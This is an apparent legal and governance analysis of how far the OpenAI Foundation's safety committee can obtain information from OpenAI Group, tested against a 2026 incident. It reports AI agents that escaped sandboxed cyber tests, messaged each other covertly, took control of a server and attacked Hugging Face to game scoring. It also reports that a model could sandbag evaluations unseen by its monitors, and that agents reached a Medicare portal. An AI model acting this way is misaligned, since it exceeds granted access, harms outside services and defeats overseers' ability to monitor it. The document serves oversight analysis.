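Corporate parents usually negotiate for financial information. When Intel listed the driver-assistance company Mobileye in 2022 and kept control of it, the two companies signed a master transaction agreement. It requires Mobileye to supply financial statements and related information for as long as Intel has to reflect Mobileye's results in its own accounts. Intel can expect such a clause to cover the cost of a safety test, but perhaps not the results.

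Contracts can also remove rights. Keesling's stock option agreement waived his statutory right to inspect. Mitchell didn't enforce the waiver, because Keesling had signed a standard form without a lawyer and nobody had discussed the waiver with him. Delaware courts are more willing to enforce a waiver against a sophisticated party with its own counsel. If the Foundation has signed one in an unpublished contract, a court would probably enforce it, unless the Foundation could show that its lawyers were really working for the company.

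Most of what a parent company knows about a subsidiary comes from group reporting, which may not depend on a special contract. The subsidiary sends monthly accounts to the parent's finance department, and the parent's internal auditors visit. In a chemicals group, head office typically expects a call within hours of a serious accident at any plant. Managers comply because the parent sets their budgets and can influence their pay.

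Google DeepMind is the closest comparison among leading AI laboratories. Alphabet owns all of it, and DeepMind's head reports to Google's chief executive, who can ask for a test result as any manager would ask a subordinate. DeepMind has no outside shareholders who could object.

The parent's power to replace the board backs up all these arrangements. A majority shareholder can often remove directors by written consent, without waiting for a meeting. It seldom has to, because directors who expect to lose their seats if they refuse will usually tell the managers to hand over the information.

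The Foundation has the same power on paper, but nine of its eleven directors would be threatening themselves.

### Limits on the information and its use

Under section 220, a corporation may restrict how a stockholder, even a controlling one, uses its records, and may black out passages unrelated to the stockholder's purpose for inspecting them. Contracts usually include similar limits. These limits make sense for AI test results because a full cyber evaluation might contain working methods of attack.

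The controlling shareholder also owes duties to the minority. Delaware's 2025 legislation treats anyone who can choose most of the directors as a controller. Class N stock lets the Foundation choose all of them, so the Foundation should count as a controller however few ordinary shares it owns. As Micheletti and colleagues explain, the definition also covers a holder without a majority if it has at least a third of the voting power and can exercise managerial authority, but the Foundation's 26% of the equity would be too little for that test.

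Being a controlling stockholder restricts the Foundation less in safety decisions than in financial ones. It could not use confidential test results to sell shares before bad news became public. But if it made the company delay a model and the danger turned out to be slight, other stockholders would find it hard to win damages. They would have to show disloyalty, because the 2025 changes to Delaware corporate law protect a controlling stockholder, in that capacity, from paying damages for carelessness.

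A parent that uses its power over the board also has some protection. Eddie Lampert, the controlling stockholder of Sears Hometown, removed two directors to stop a plan to liquidate part of the business. In the Sears Hometown litigation (2024), the Court of Chancery held that he owed duties to the company and its minority stockholders in removing them, but had not breached those duties because he acted in good faith to prevent what he saw as serious harm. Removing directors who hide a dangerous model should be at least as easy to defend.

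A stock-market listing would make OpenAI Group subject to Regulation FD, a federal rule that stops a listed company from giving important unpublished information to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, unless it also tells the public. The rule makes an exception for people who owe the company a duty of trust or expressly agree to keep the information confidential. The shared directors should therefore be able to continue receiving information as before. Kolter and Christiano, as observers, would probably have to sign confidentiality agreements, and they should make sure these let them share documents with the whole safety committee.

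A sale of shares by the Foundation could also be insider trading if the committee knew that a major model had failed its tests and the failure was not public. The Foundation could reduce this risk by scheduling sales in advance, while it had no such information, or by separating its investment staff from the committee. It shouldn't ask for fewer test results to avoid the problem.

### The public benefit statement

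Stockholders of a public benefit corporation have an additional right under section 366 of the corporation law. At least every two years, the corporation must send them, without being asked, a statement about how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people its conduct materially affects.

The statement gives the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of whether the corporation succeeded. Because the company's public benefit is OpenAI's mission, the statement should cover safety. But the board chooses the standards, and it need not use an outside auditor unless the certificate or bylaws require one. For example, the board could report how many safety evaluations the company completed without disclosing the scores.

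The California memorandum goes further by requiring public reports on progress toward the mission at least once a year. These reports should be more useful to outsiders than a private statement, but they give the Foundation no information that the public doesn't also have. Yearly reports are also too infrequent to help the Foundation with a model that is about to launch.

### The rights side by side

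The dagger marks rights that depend at least partly on contracts between the Foundation and the company that are not public.

| | Statutory stockholder right | Typical negotiated right | The Foundation's right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board papers | Minutes, plus materials connected with board action, after a sworn demand | Financial reports and budgets, with board papers through directors or an observer | The committee's chair receives all regular board information and any extra board information on AI safety† |
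| Safety evaluations | Only if connected with board action, or through the narrow route | Rarely mentioned; a general right to examine records may exclude trade secrets | The committee can oversee testing and withhold approval of a release†; the Foundation can request research† |
| Access to models and staff | None | Visits and talks with officers at reasonable times | Models, research and employees without charge, with the Foundation's board deciding disputes† |
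| Notice of incidents | None | Sometimes covers lawsuits or defaults; a parent's group policy may cover accidents | The memorandum does not require the company to notify the Foundation; the chair learns what reaches the company's board† |

The Foundation's clearest advantage is the safety committee's power to stop a release. A parent company might negotiate a veto over mergers or new debt, but hardly any can block a product launch on safety grounds. Not For Private Gain called this approval right the most important improvement on OpenAI's original proposal. It also described the overall result as a "significant downgrade" from the management-level control the nonprofit had before.

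Under the services agreement, the Foundation's own board settles disputes over access by deciding what access the Foundation needs. This is also unusual, because a court has to decide when a venture investor and a company disagree about what the investor may see. Investors' agreements often tie access to a percentage of the shares or end it when the company goes public, but the California Attorney General's memorandum sets neither limit on the Foundation's access.

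In other respects, Section 220 treats the Foundation like any other stockholder. The Foundation can demand the same nine categories of records as an employee with a few shares, and it is subject to the same oath and five-day wait. Its position is more secure because its Class N shares also count as stock, so it could sell every ordinary share it owns and still make a demand. It would then have difficulty claiming that it needed the records to value its investment.

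In practice, an ordinary parent company may be more likely than the Foundation to receive information that nobody thought to request. Accident reports and audit findings reach it routinely, and its staff notice when one is missing. The memorandum sets up a similar routine for the state, whose attorney general can meet senior people at the company every quarter. The Foundation has no equivalent meeting, unless an unpublished contract provides for one.

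### A cyber evaluation wanted in a week

Suppose a new model is due for release in a week, and the controlling shareholder wants the full results of the tests that measured how well the model can carry out cyberattacks.

The first comparison is with a parent that owns 60% of another AI developer. A sworn demand under section 220 would be almost useless to it. The developer has until the end of launch day, five business days after the demand, to respond, and if it stays silent, the parent can't sue until Wednesday. The parent would also need evidence of wrongdoing, or some other proper purpose, and the raw results probably aren't among the records section 220 covers.

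The parent's contract helps a little more, because it lets the parent ask to examine the records and talk to the head of security at a reasonable time. If the developer claimed that the results were trade secrets, the parent could sign a confidentiality agreement. If the developer still refused, the parent could sue for breach of contract and ask for an urgent order, but it might not get one in time.

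The parent's chief executive would call the developer's, and a director the parent had appointed would formally request the results the same afternoon. They would probably arrive on Wednesday or Thursday and go straight to the parent's own security department. If the results were alarming, the parent would ask the developer's board to postpone the launch, and the directors would know that the parent could replace them.

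The Foundation's safety committee can tell OpenAI Group that it won't approve a release until it has seen the full results. If the approval contract contains what California was promised, the launch then has to wait. The company can still insist that committee members read the results in a secure room.

The Foundation can also demand the results under the services agreement. If the company offered only a summary, the Foundation's board would probably have to meet to settle the dispute, because Altman is a director and could block a unanimous written consent. Other directors who sit on both boards would also need persuading, so the Foundation might not finish by the following Tuesday. The committee's refusal to approve the release doesn't depend on this process.

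The Foundation has the stronger legal position because its safety committee can stop the launch by withholding approval, while the parent has to persuade or replace a board. But full test results can include thousands of attempted attacks, each with a long record of what the model did, and the Foundation has no known security department to read them. Kolter and Christiano could examine a sample and question the company's testers about it. If they needed more time, the committee could hold the release until outside evaluators had read the rest. It could easily do that for one model, but if every release waited while the Foundation looked for readers, the other members would soon be tempted to accept the summary.

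## A test of the rights in the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The earliest public evidence that the safety committee knew about the attack dates from 21 July, eight days after it ended and eight weeks after an OpenAI team first noticed agents getting around their restrictions. None of the Foundation's published rights clearly required the company to tell the committee sooner.

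Most of the facts come from two reports of 26 August 2026, OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two METR researchers and one from the safety group Redwood Research wrote the METR report.

### From the first messages to the public disclosure

The company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, which take long series of actions by themselves, and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging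 Face, and METR concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the test would be scored.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | Public evidence that the company's board or the safety committee knew | Right that required the company to tell them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, which dated from 12 May, and getting forbidden internet access | That team | None | None |
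| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a cyber test | On-call staff, who advised that stopping the test was not required | None | None |
| 4–5 July | Agents crashed an internal server; responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Responders and their leaders, who did not know about the messages | None | None in the published documents |
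| 7 July | The company resumed its cyber tests | Whoever approved the restart, whom OpenAI has not named | None | The approval right, if it covers restarts |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Apparently nobody | None | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Staff knew of the attack by the next day, but not who was behind it | None beyond the public announcement | None |
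| 20 July | OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack | Responders, and executive leadership during the response | None for that day | Paragraph 10, for the committee's chair, once managers told the board |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | Everyone | The committee: OpenAI said it was briefing it. The board: none | Paragraph 10, as above |

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff worked out that agents were using the internal server to leave each other messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the incident response still did not know about the messages on 5 July. Their staff took the server offline and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The company then resumed testing, and agents were communicating again by 8 July.

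On 6 July OpenAI also told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about a flaw the agents had found in it. An outside supplier therefore learned about part of the problem two weeks before the first sign that the committee did.

OpenAI needed outside help to discover its part in the attack. The alert on 19 July concerned later activity directed at OpenAI's own systems. While investigating the alert, responders found some of Hugging Face's credentials and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack it had disclosed.

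### What each right would have delivered before the attack

Paragraph 10 entitled Kolter to any note about the compromised server that managers sent the company's directors on 5 or 6 July. It gave him no right to be told about the server if they sent the directors nothing.

The quarterly employee disclosures under SB 53 could have been too slow. If a member of the May team had filed a report on 26 May and the company had taken three months to share it, the directors would have received it on 26 August, the day OpenAI published its technical report. The employee would also have had to believe that the activity posed a catastrophic risk when nobody yet thought it was important.

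A director of the company could have demanded the May team's records at any time under section 220(d), but no director is known to have had a reason to. The Foundation's right as a stockholder was weaker. If it had sent a sworn demand on Monday 6 July, the company could have taken until 13 July to reply, when the agents had already been inside Hugging Face's systems for two days.

The services agreement also depends on a request, though a request made months earlier might have been enough. Outside evaluators already working at the company in June could have recognized what the messages meant, but the Foundation isn't known to have sent any evaluators.

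The approval right is harder to judge because the contract is unpublished. A release review would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the attack, since it was a research prototype. OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model" in its disclosure of 21 July, but a week later the company said it had never intended to release the model. The difference matters because the Preparedness Framework covers only some internal models.

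The approval right could have mattered most on 7 July, when the company restarted cyber tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of a server. That was a security decision in the ordinary sense. The company needed the committee's approval if the contract covers such restarts, but managers could act alone if it covers only releases. There is no public sign that the company asked for approval.

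A standing order from the committee to report incidents would probably have done more than any of these rights. Responders opened an incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July. If the order had required notice within 24 hours of any security incident involving a model, the notice would have been due the following evening, before testing resumed and more than four days before agents first broke into Hugging Face.

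The notice might not have prevented the attack. It would have described a compromised server but probably not the messages, because the leaders of the response didn't know about them. Kolter could still have asked what the agents had been doing with the server, and the on-call staff from 27 June could have told him.

### Why the committee may not have known

A committee that takes no visible action may have had no chance to act, because management either didn't know about the danger or knew and didn't report it. The committee may also have heard about the danger and done nothing. Each possibility would need a different remedy, and the evidence for each varies with the date.

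The best explanation for May and June is that senior management didn't know. OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the attack, and says that some of them should have led to an earlier response. Companies don't usually volunteer this kind of failure, which makes the account more believable. But it is less damaging than saying that executives knew and kept quiet.

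OpenAI's account also leaves out what Sam Altman or other executives knew before 20 July. It says only that the messages and their significance were not apparent to "leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so people outside the response team may have known about some of them, though the remark doesn't show that anyone senior did.

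From 5 July it becomes more plausible that management knew something important and didn't pass it on, because the leaders of the response now knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. That was serious even without the messages. OpenAI's technical report says that teams reported regularly to executive leadership, but this refers to the period after the company had identified the scope of the activity. It doesn't say whether anyone told executives on 5 July or whether executives told either board.

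No published evidence suggests that the committee knew before the attack and failed to act, but none rules it out. Not For Private Gain says it doesn't know whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier failures. It has asked OpenAI to explain, in its first annual report on the mission, how it kept the committee informed.

METR's investigation can't establish who knew what, because its agreed scope left out the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7–13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all the records it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. On either account, the investigators had little chance to find out why the warning of 27 June went no further.

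OpenAI's technical report leaves the same gap. It focuses on technical lessons and says the company is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. The committee should ask for the results of that review, which ought to show who reported what to whom.

The critics think the attack was avoidable. Not For Private Gain points to the advice of 27 June, the restart on 7 July and OpenAI's failure to run its monitors of the agents' reasoning during these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. California makes a similar allegation in its lawsuit.

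OpenAI answers that these warnings are clearer in hindsight. It had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped by combining flaws nobody had known about. It also accepts part of the criticism, since it calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack.

OpenAI is right that the flaws were new, but by 6 July it knew that its agents could find such flaws, because it had just reported one to JFrog. That makes the restart on 7 July the hardest decision to defend, and the one on which a question from the committee would have been most useful.

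### The committee's part in the investigation

OpenAI has described the committee's role in the investigation several times, each time a little differently. On 21 July it said that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls and their effects. On 24 July a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was conducting its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it would review the matter with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group once it had completed its own review.

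These statements can all be true, but they describe different amounts of influence. A committee that oversees an investigation can choose the questions and insist on more interviews, while one that receives the findings at the end can mostly only comment on them.

The technical report doesn't say whether the committee received a draft, asked for changes or approved the plan. It says that the investigation and the repairs have been "subject to review through OpenAI's established safety governance processes", and describes in general terms what the committee does. OpenAI's shorter public summary of the same day doesn't mention the committee.

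The committee had good reason to set the scope itself. METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had access to more than a thousand complete records of what agents did and thought. They praised the company for being forthcoming. But OpenAI set the dates, and METR's staff didn't examine how information moved through the company, which is what an oversight body most needs to know.

The committee can also obtain more than METR could publish. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. The committee also doesn't need an invitation, so it doesn't have to worry about discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. METR acknowledged that this worry affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

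Legal privilege could be a greater obstacle. OpenAI says its response involved outside lawyers and experts hired to assist them, including the security firm CrowdStrike. The company might therefore claim privilege over CrowdStrike's findings and withhold them from Kolter because he is only an observer. Committee members who sit on the company's board would have a much stronger claim to see them.

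Former employees are another source. Two of the three safety researchers who wrote to the committee in October, after OpenAI dismissed them, had worked on the investigation. Korbak and colleagues say Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and Mikita Balesni was also involved. The committee can ask to interview both without using its rights against the company, although their confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say. OpenAI has accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, which is a reason to check their accounts against documents but not to ignore them.

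### The training pauses and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed its research after the incident. It immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let projects resume one at a time. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the attack.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

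The announcement says that the slowdown caused great cost and delay, but it doesn't mention the committee. Nor do the company's posts of 1 and 3 September about its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee ordered the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards. The committee may have been involved, since companies often leave their boards out of public announcements.

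Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that AI companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. It matters to the committee whether this pause was voluntary. If managers chose to pause, they might have thought they could also choose when to restart, but if the committee required the pause under paragraph 11, the restart presumably needed its agreement.

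The restart on 28 August is therefore a good test of how far the approval right extends beyond releases. The company had held the run back until new safety and security requirements were in place, so it can hardly claim that restarting it wasn't a safety and security decision. A Foundation director should ask for either the record of the committee's approval or the clause that made approval unnecessary.

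The decision about Astra was more important. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the model having reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

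The committee had four weeks between the first warning and the release to ask for the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report and anything else it wanted. If the approval contract matches what OpenAI promised California, the committee must have approved the release or at least not objected. OpenAI doesn't say in its posts on the release which of these happened, or whether the committee asked for more evidence. Kolter's testimony about earlier delays dates from May, so it can't have concerned this decision. Christiano joined the committee six days after the release.

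The committee should have had difficult questions about Astra. OpenAI's monitors look for dangerous behavior by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. In tests that pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught.

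OpenAI also had encouraging results. In tests modeled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into surrounding systems 56% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra never tried. A committee member might reasonably ask how much weight to give Astra's result if Astra can hide what it's doing. OpenAI answers that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. That is fair, but the committee would need to see the underlying tests to judge it.

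Not For Private Gain raises a more basic problem with the review. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but it hadn't done so when it designated Astra. The critics say the company was therefore improvising its safeguards when it should have been following a standard it had already set. OpenAI published much of what it was doing, and it promised in August to revise the framework. Still, the committee had to judge Astra without a settled standard for a Critical model, so the full evidence mattered more than usual.

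### GPT-6.1 Astra and the Medicare portal

OpenAI later shelved another version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may have asked for this, but its part in the decision is not publicly documented.

Shelving a model can leave the committee with less information than releasing it would. Managers don't need approval to withdraw a model, so the committee loses its usual opportunity to insist on the test results, which may be unusually alarming. The company may also keep using the model internally or train another one in the same way. To find out why managers shelved it, the committee would have to require a report under Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, or make an explanation a condition of approving the next release.

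The Medicare incident is a clearer test of reporting, because OpenAI knew about it for some time before telling the Australian government. The company learned in August of access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reported it in September. In late July, OpenAI had said it would continue to notify the owners of services its models had accessed, but it didn't give a deadline or say it would also notify the committee.

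The committee was already receiving briefings on the Hugging Face incident that summer, so managers had an obvious opportunity to mention the portal. Whether they did doesn't appear to be public. If they did, the committee may have known before Australia, and its members should explain whether they pressed the company to report sooner. If managers didn't mention it, anyone at OpenAI who already knew about the access can hardly plead ignorance.

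The company had spent the weeks since the Hugging Face attack improving how it handled incidents, but Kolter was still entitled to hear about the portal only if managers told the company's board.

### The missing duty to notify the committee

No public document appears to require the company to notify the committee of an incident. The committee has to ask for reports or rely on what managers tell the company's board.

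Other people do have deadlines in their favor:

| Who receives the information | What they receive | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security and research staff | Alerts from the new monitors | OpenAI aims for 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, as SB 53 defines them | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
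| The company's officers and directors | Employees' safety disclosures under SB 53 | At least once a quarter |
| The safety committee | Notice of an incident | No published deadline |

SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly, so the Hugging Face attack may not have qualified. But the law at least makes the company decide whether it must report an incident to the state, while the Foundation's published documents require no similar decision about reporting to the committee.

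OpenAI has begun to fix its internal reporting. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. The company is also writing a protocol that will specify which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart. OpenAI lists alignment, safety and security among the teams, but its description of the protocol doesn't include a role for the committee.

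The committee should ask for one, and it should be careful about what triggers a notice. OpenAI plans to base escalation on severity. That works only if the people who see the first signs judge them correctly, and on 27 June on-call staff judged that the test could continue. A trigger based on plain facts would be safer. The company could have to notify the committee whenever:

- an agent obtains access that nobody gave it;
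- agents communicate when they are supposed to be isolated;
- the company plans to restart a test after a security incident.

With a 24-hour deadline, the first two triggers would have produced notices by about 27 May and 28 June, if the staff who saw the activity had reported it. The third would have given the committee a chance to object before 7 July.

The main objection is that there could be too many notices. The company launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests alone, and most misbehavior by agents is harmless. Part-time directors who receive fifty notices a week will soon stop reading them. The company could instead send a daily summary, with immediate notice only when an agent reaches a system outside its test. The Foundation would still need someone to read the summaries and spot patterns.

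The first notice needn't include details of unrepaired flaws, which managers might also worry about circulating. It could cover in three sentences what the agents did, whether the test is still running and who is in charge of the response.

OpenAI continues to change its procedures. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, and on 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which has a section on incident response and disclosure. The committee can use such posts as evidence of what the company considers normal practice, but the Foundation can't enforce them.

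The unpublished approval contract may already contain a duty to notify. Kolter and his colleagues should be able to check whether it does and, if so, should find out whether the company met that duty on 5 July.

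## What can be done if information is withheld

According to IBTimes UK's account of the state's complaint, OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The safety committee might reasonably want the records of every incident. If managers sent it a two-page summary instead, the Foundation could ask again in writing, delay the next release, use its power to settle disputes under the services agreement, sue, or remove the company's directors.

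### The Foundation's remedies

A letter needs only Kolter's signature. The more drastic steps need a vote, and most of the voters also direct the company.

| Remedy | Who decides | Effect of the shared boards | Likelihood of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again through the chair | Kolter alone | None, since he isn't a director of the company | High |
| Withhold safety approval | The safety committee, presumably by majority | Some: three of its five members probably sit on the company's board | Good before a release, poor at other times |
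| Make a binding determination under the services agreement | The Foundation's board | Strong: at least four shared directors must agree | Fairly low |
| Sue on the contracts | The Foundation's board | Very strong: shared directors would be suing a company they direct | Low |
| Remove directors | The Foundation's board | Very strong: shared directors would be voting on their own seats or their colleagues' | Very low, except against one person |

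Kolter should address his second request to the company's whole board rather than to the manager who sent the summary. Managers will probably send their answer to the directors, and paragraph 10 entitles him to anything on AI safety that the board receives. The letter also gives each of the nine directors a personal reason to press for the records, because Delaware courts can find that directors acted in bad faith if they knowingly ignored a warning about a serious danger. Kolter should list the records, set a deadline and ask for any refusal in writing, because the Foundation will need proof of it at every later step.

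The committee can withhold approval without going to court or to the full board, and the company bears most of the cost. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report. That is about $109 million a day. Delaying one model would put only a fraction of that revenue at risk, but managers would still want the delay to end. The committee has held up releases before, so withholding approval is the most likely formal remedy.

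The Foundation's board could make a binding determination easier to reach by authorizing a committee of Kolter and Christiano, in advance, to decide what information the Foundation needs. Delaware law lets a board give a committee most of its powers. Directors who sit on both boards may find it easier to approve a general procedure before a dispute than to overrule the company's managers during one. The company might object that the memorandum leaves the decision to the "NFP Board", so the resolution creating the committee should say that it acts with the board's full power.

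In a lawsuit, the Foundation would ask a judge to order the company to hand over the records, and perhaps to stop a release in the meantime. Delaware courts make such orders when the contract is clear and money would not make up for the breach. The Foundation could easily argue that money would not, since the committee would still not know what the agents did. The Court of Chancery can hear an urgent request within days, and in 2022 it scheduled the trial in Twitter's case against Elon Musk for about three months after Twitter sued. A stockholder's lawsuit for records has recently taken much longer. However, the unpublished contracts may require private arbitration or name a slower court.

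Kolter and Christiano probably couldn't bring this lawsuit by themselves. In Schoon v. Smith (2008), Delaware's Supreme Court refused to let a director sue on behalf of his corporation when its board had not sued. California law gives directors of its own charities more room to sue, but the Foundation is a Delaware corporation, and it is doubtful whether that rule would help its directors.

Removing directors is legally simple but hard in practice, as OpenAI's history shows. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company agreed to take him back. The board had full legal authority to dismiss him but had published almost no evidence for its claim. Adam D'Angelo, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, now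 sits on the boards of both the Foundation and the Group.

The Foundation is therefore unlikely to replace the whole company board over a withheld document. It might remove one director who personally hid a report, because the other ten members of its own board could vote without risking their seats. It could also add a director with expertise in AI safety without removing anyone, if the company's rules on board size allow it. That director would have a statutory right to inspect the records of all 80 incidents.

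### Whom the memorandum binds

The company is not a party to the California memorandum. The memorandum does define "OpenAI" as the nonprofit and its subsidiaries, and several paragraphs describe what "OpenAI" or "the PBC" will do. But a parent's signature does not normally bind its subsidiary, and the company took its present form only the day after the signing.

California might still argue that the company accepted the terms. A lawyer for the for-profit business signed the memorandum, and the company benefited when the state let the recapitalization go ahead. Courts sometimes hold a business to an agreement if it has knowingly accepted the benefits. But the lawyer signed "on behalf of OpenAI, Inc.", which suggests that the parties meant to bind only the nonprofit. It is safer to assume that the memorandum applies to the company through the Foundation's control and contracts.

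This indirect route could still be powerful. If the company stopped sending Kolter its board papers, California could sue the Foundation for failing to secure what it had promised. Under paragraph 24 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, both parties accept the jurisdiction of the Superior Court in San Francisco. A judge there might order the Foundation to enforce its contract or use its votes. The nine shared directors would then have to act against the company, whatever they thought of the dispute.

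The Foundation might respond that it had only described its plans. The memorandum calls its numbered terms "Representations", which usually means statements of fact, but introduces them with the words "It is therefore agreed". The second phrase should carry more weight, because clauses on disputes and termination make little sense in a non-binding document. Attorney General Rob Bonta also called the terms concessions his office had secured in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), issued the day after the signing.

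The Foundation cannot enforce these promises against the company, because the Foundation made them. It can use the memorandum as evidence of what an ambiguous contract was meant to achieve. Kolter can also write to the attorney general. The memorandum doesn't forbid this or require a vote first, although confidentiality duties may limit what he can enclose. Writing to the state takes little effort, and the company would find that letter harder to ignore than another one to its own board.

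Paragraph 28 of the memorandum reserves all of the California attorney general's rights, and paragraph 23 leaves both parties' rights in other litigation undecided. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The state's decision not to object to the recapitalization depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told it, so a serious falsehood could reopen the recapitalization, though unwinding it would be extremely difficult now that new investors have bought shares.

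In a request published by the Economic Security Project in May 2026, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the agreement before a stock-market listing and assess whether the Foundation's governance provides independent oversight. This request is more relevant to withheld information than the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, which urged California to move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. That transfer might protect the money, but it would give the safety committee no additional information.

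Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said in Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* that she was "not shy" and would file a lawsuit if she had to. Delaware does not appear to have sued over the Foundation's oversight. Jennings also expected the safety expert among the independent directors to report any problem immediately. The California memorandum contains no such duty, so Kolter should ask her office whether the Delaware statement includes one, and to whom he would report.

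### What the states may learn

Under paragraph 18, senior people from the company must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must work with the state on an agenda and provide timely information about its operations and progress toward the mission. Jennings's office said it would also monitor the company quarterly.

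| Subject | California | The Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Regular contact with the company | Quarterly meetings with senior staff | Board meetings, through shared directors and observers |
| The approval contract | A copy, and prompt copies of material amendments | Its own copy, as a party |
| Changes to the safety committee's authority | Advance notice of material changes | Makes the changes |
| Changes to Class N rights | 21 days' notice, with all material facts | Decides whether to consent |
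| Test results and incident records | No specific right in the memorandum, but the state can use subpoenas | Oversight, the approval right and the services agreement |

These arrangements could leave the state better informed than the Foundation. The company's managers might tell Bonta's staff about an incident that Kolter has not heard about. The memorandum does not require either side to pass the information on, and it does not reserve a place for the safety committee at the meetings. The Foundation should ask for every agenda and briefing paper, and Kolter should ask to attend.

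The quarterly meetings may not have given California enough information. Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena also covered other cybersecurity incidents and risks. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission required OpenAI to produce documents about its safety incidents, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The Foundation has no subpoena power over the company, but the safety committee should ask for unredacted copies of whatever the company gives either agency.

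Under the strictest notice rule, in paragraph 19, the Foundation must write to California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the mission in the company's certificate, a material reduction in Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Paragraph 20 requires the notice to contain all the material facts, and the 21 days do not start until it does. A notice that arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday counts as arriving on Monday. The attorney general can request more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

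This gives California time to go to court but no veto. Paragraph 11, on changes to the safety committee's authority, is weaker because it requires advance notice without saying how much, so a single day might be enough. An amendment to the approval contract need only reach the state "promptly", which could mean after it takes effect. The state could argue that an amendment narrowing the committee's approval right also changes the committee's authority and so needs advance notice.

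### California's lawsuit

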